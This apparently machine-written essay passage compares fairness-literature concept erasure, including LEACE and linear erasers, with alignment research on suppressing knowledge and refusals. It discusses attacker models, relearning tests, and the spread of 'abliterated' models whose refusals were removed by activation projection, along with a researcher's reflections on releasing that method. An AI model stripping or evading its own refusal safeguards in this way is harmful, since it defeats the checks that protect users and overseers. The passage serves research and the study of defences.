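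Alignment researchers have paid close attention to the difference between information a model contains and information it uses. Roger tried to measure use with his swap test, and he had already told a critic of his GPT-2 experiment that a classifier finds a correlation, not a causal story. Arditi and colleagues changed activations both to remove refusals and to add them, and Zhao and colleagues designed a separate task to distinguish judging a request as harmful from refusing it.

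*LEACE* also gives an exact statement of how presence and use are related. If X is the model's hidden state and everything after it is calculated from X, then for any concept Z

I(output; Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The output can't contain more information about gender than the hidden state does, so if the hidden state contains none, the model cannot use gender.

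Complete erasure is therefore sufficient to prevent a model from using the information, but not always necessary, since the inequality does not imply the converse. Linear erasers do not erase information completely, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so those layers may use what linear classifiers miss. *LEACE* acknowledges this by requiring the class of classifiers to be expressive enough relative to the model.

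Early debiasing work lacked direct tests of whether a model uses the information it encodes, because those tests came after Gonen and Goldberg's paper. Ravfogel and his collaborators helped develop them within the fairness literature, so alignment researchers did not have to invent them from scratch.

### What alignment researchers added

Researchers studying dangerous abilities had to specify an attacker, which debiasing researchers had mostly not done. Stating whether the attacker has the model's weights, as Łucki and colleagues do, can settle an apparent disagreement about whether a model is safe, since it may be safe only against attackers without them. The classifiers in debiasing experiments acted somewhat like attackers, but few researchers asked who would mount such an attack or what resources it would take.

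The other main addition is the relearning test, which can reveal knowledge in the weights that a probe misses. Fairness research has a related method, refitting a classifier after erasure, but it measures how a new classifier uses fixed vectors rather than what the model's weights still hold.

The refusal work also provided evidence, rare in this kind of research, of what people do with an attack that takes few resources. According to the supervisor's retrospective, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have "abliterated" in their names, a reference to an adaptation of the projection method. Three have more than 100,000 downloads each. These figures don't show how people used the models, and many of the models may be near duplicates.

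Before publication, he thought releasing the method was clearly fine. Anyone who seriously wanted a model without refusals could already fine-tune one cheaply, so he expected little demand for another way. He now says he was wrong about the demand, probably because projection is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good tools and tutorials for it. He still believes that models without refusals would have been available either way. But his experience suggests that the effort and money needed to recover a suppressed ability affect how many people will do it, even when every method already requires little of either.
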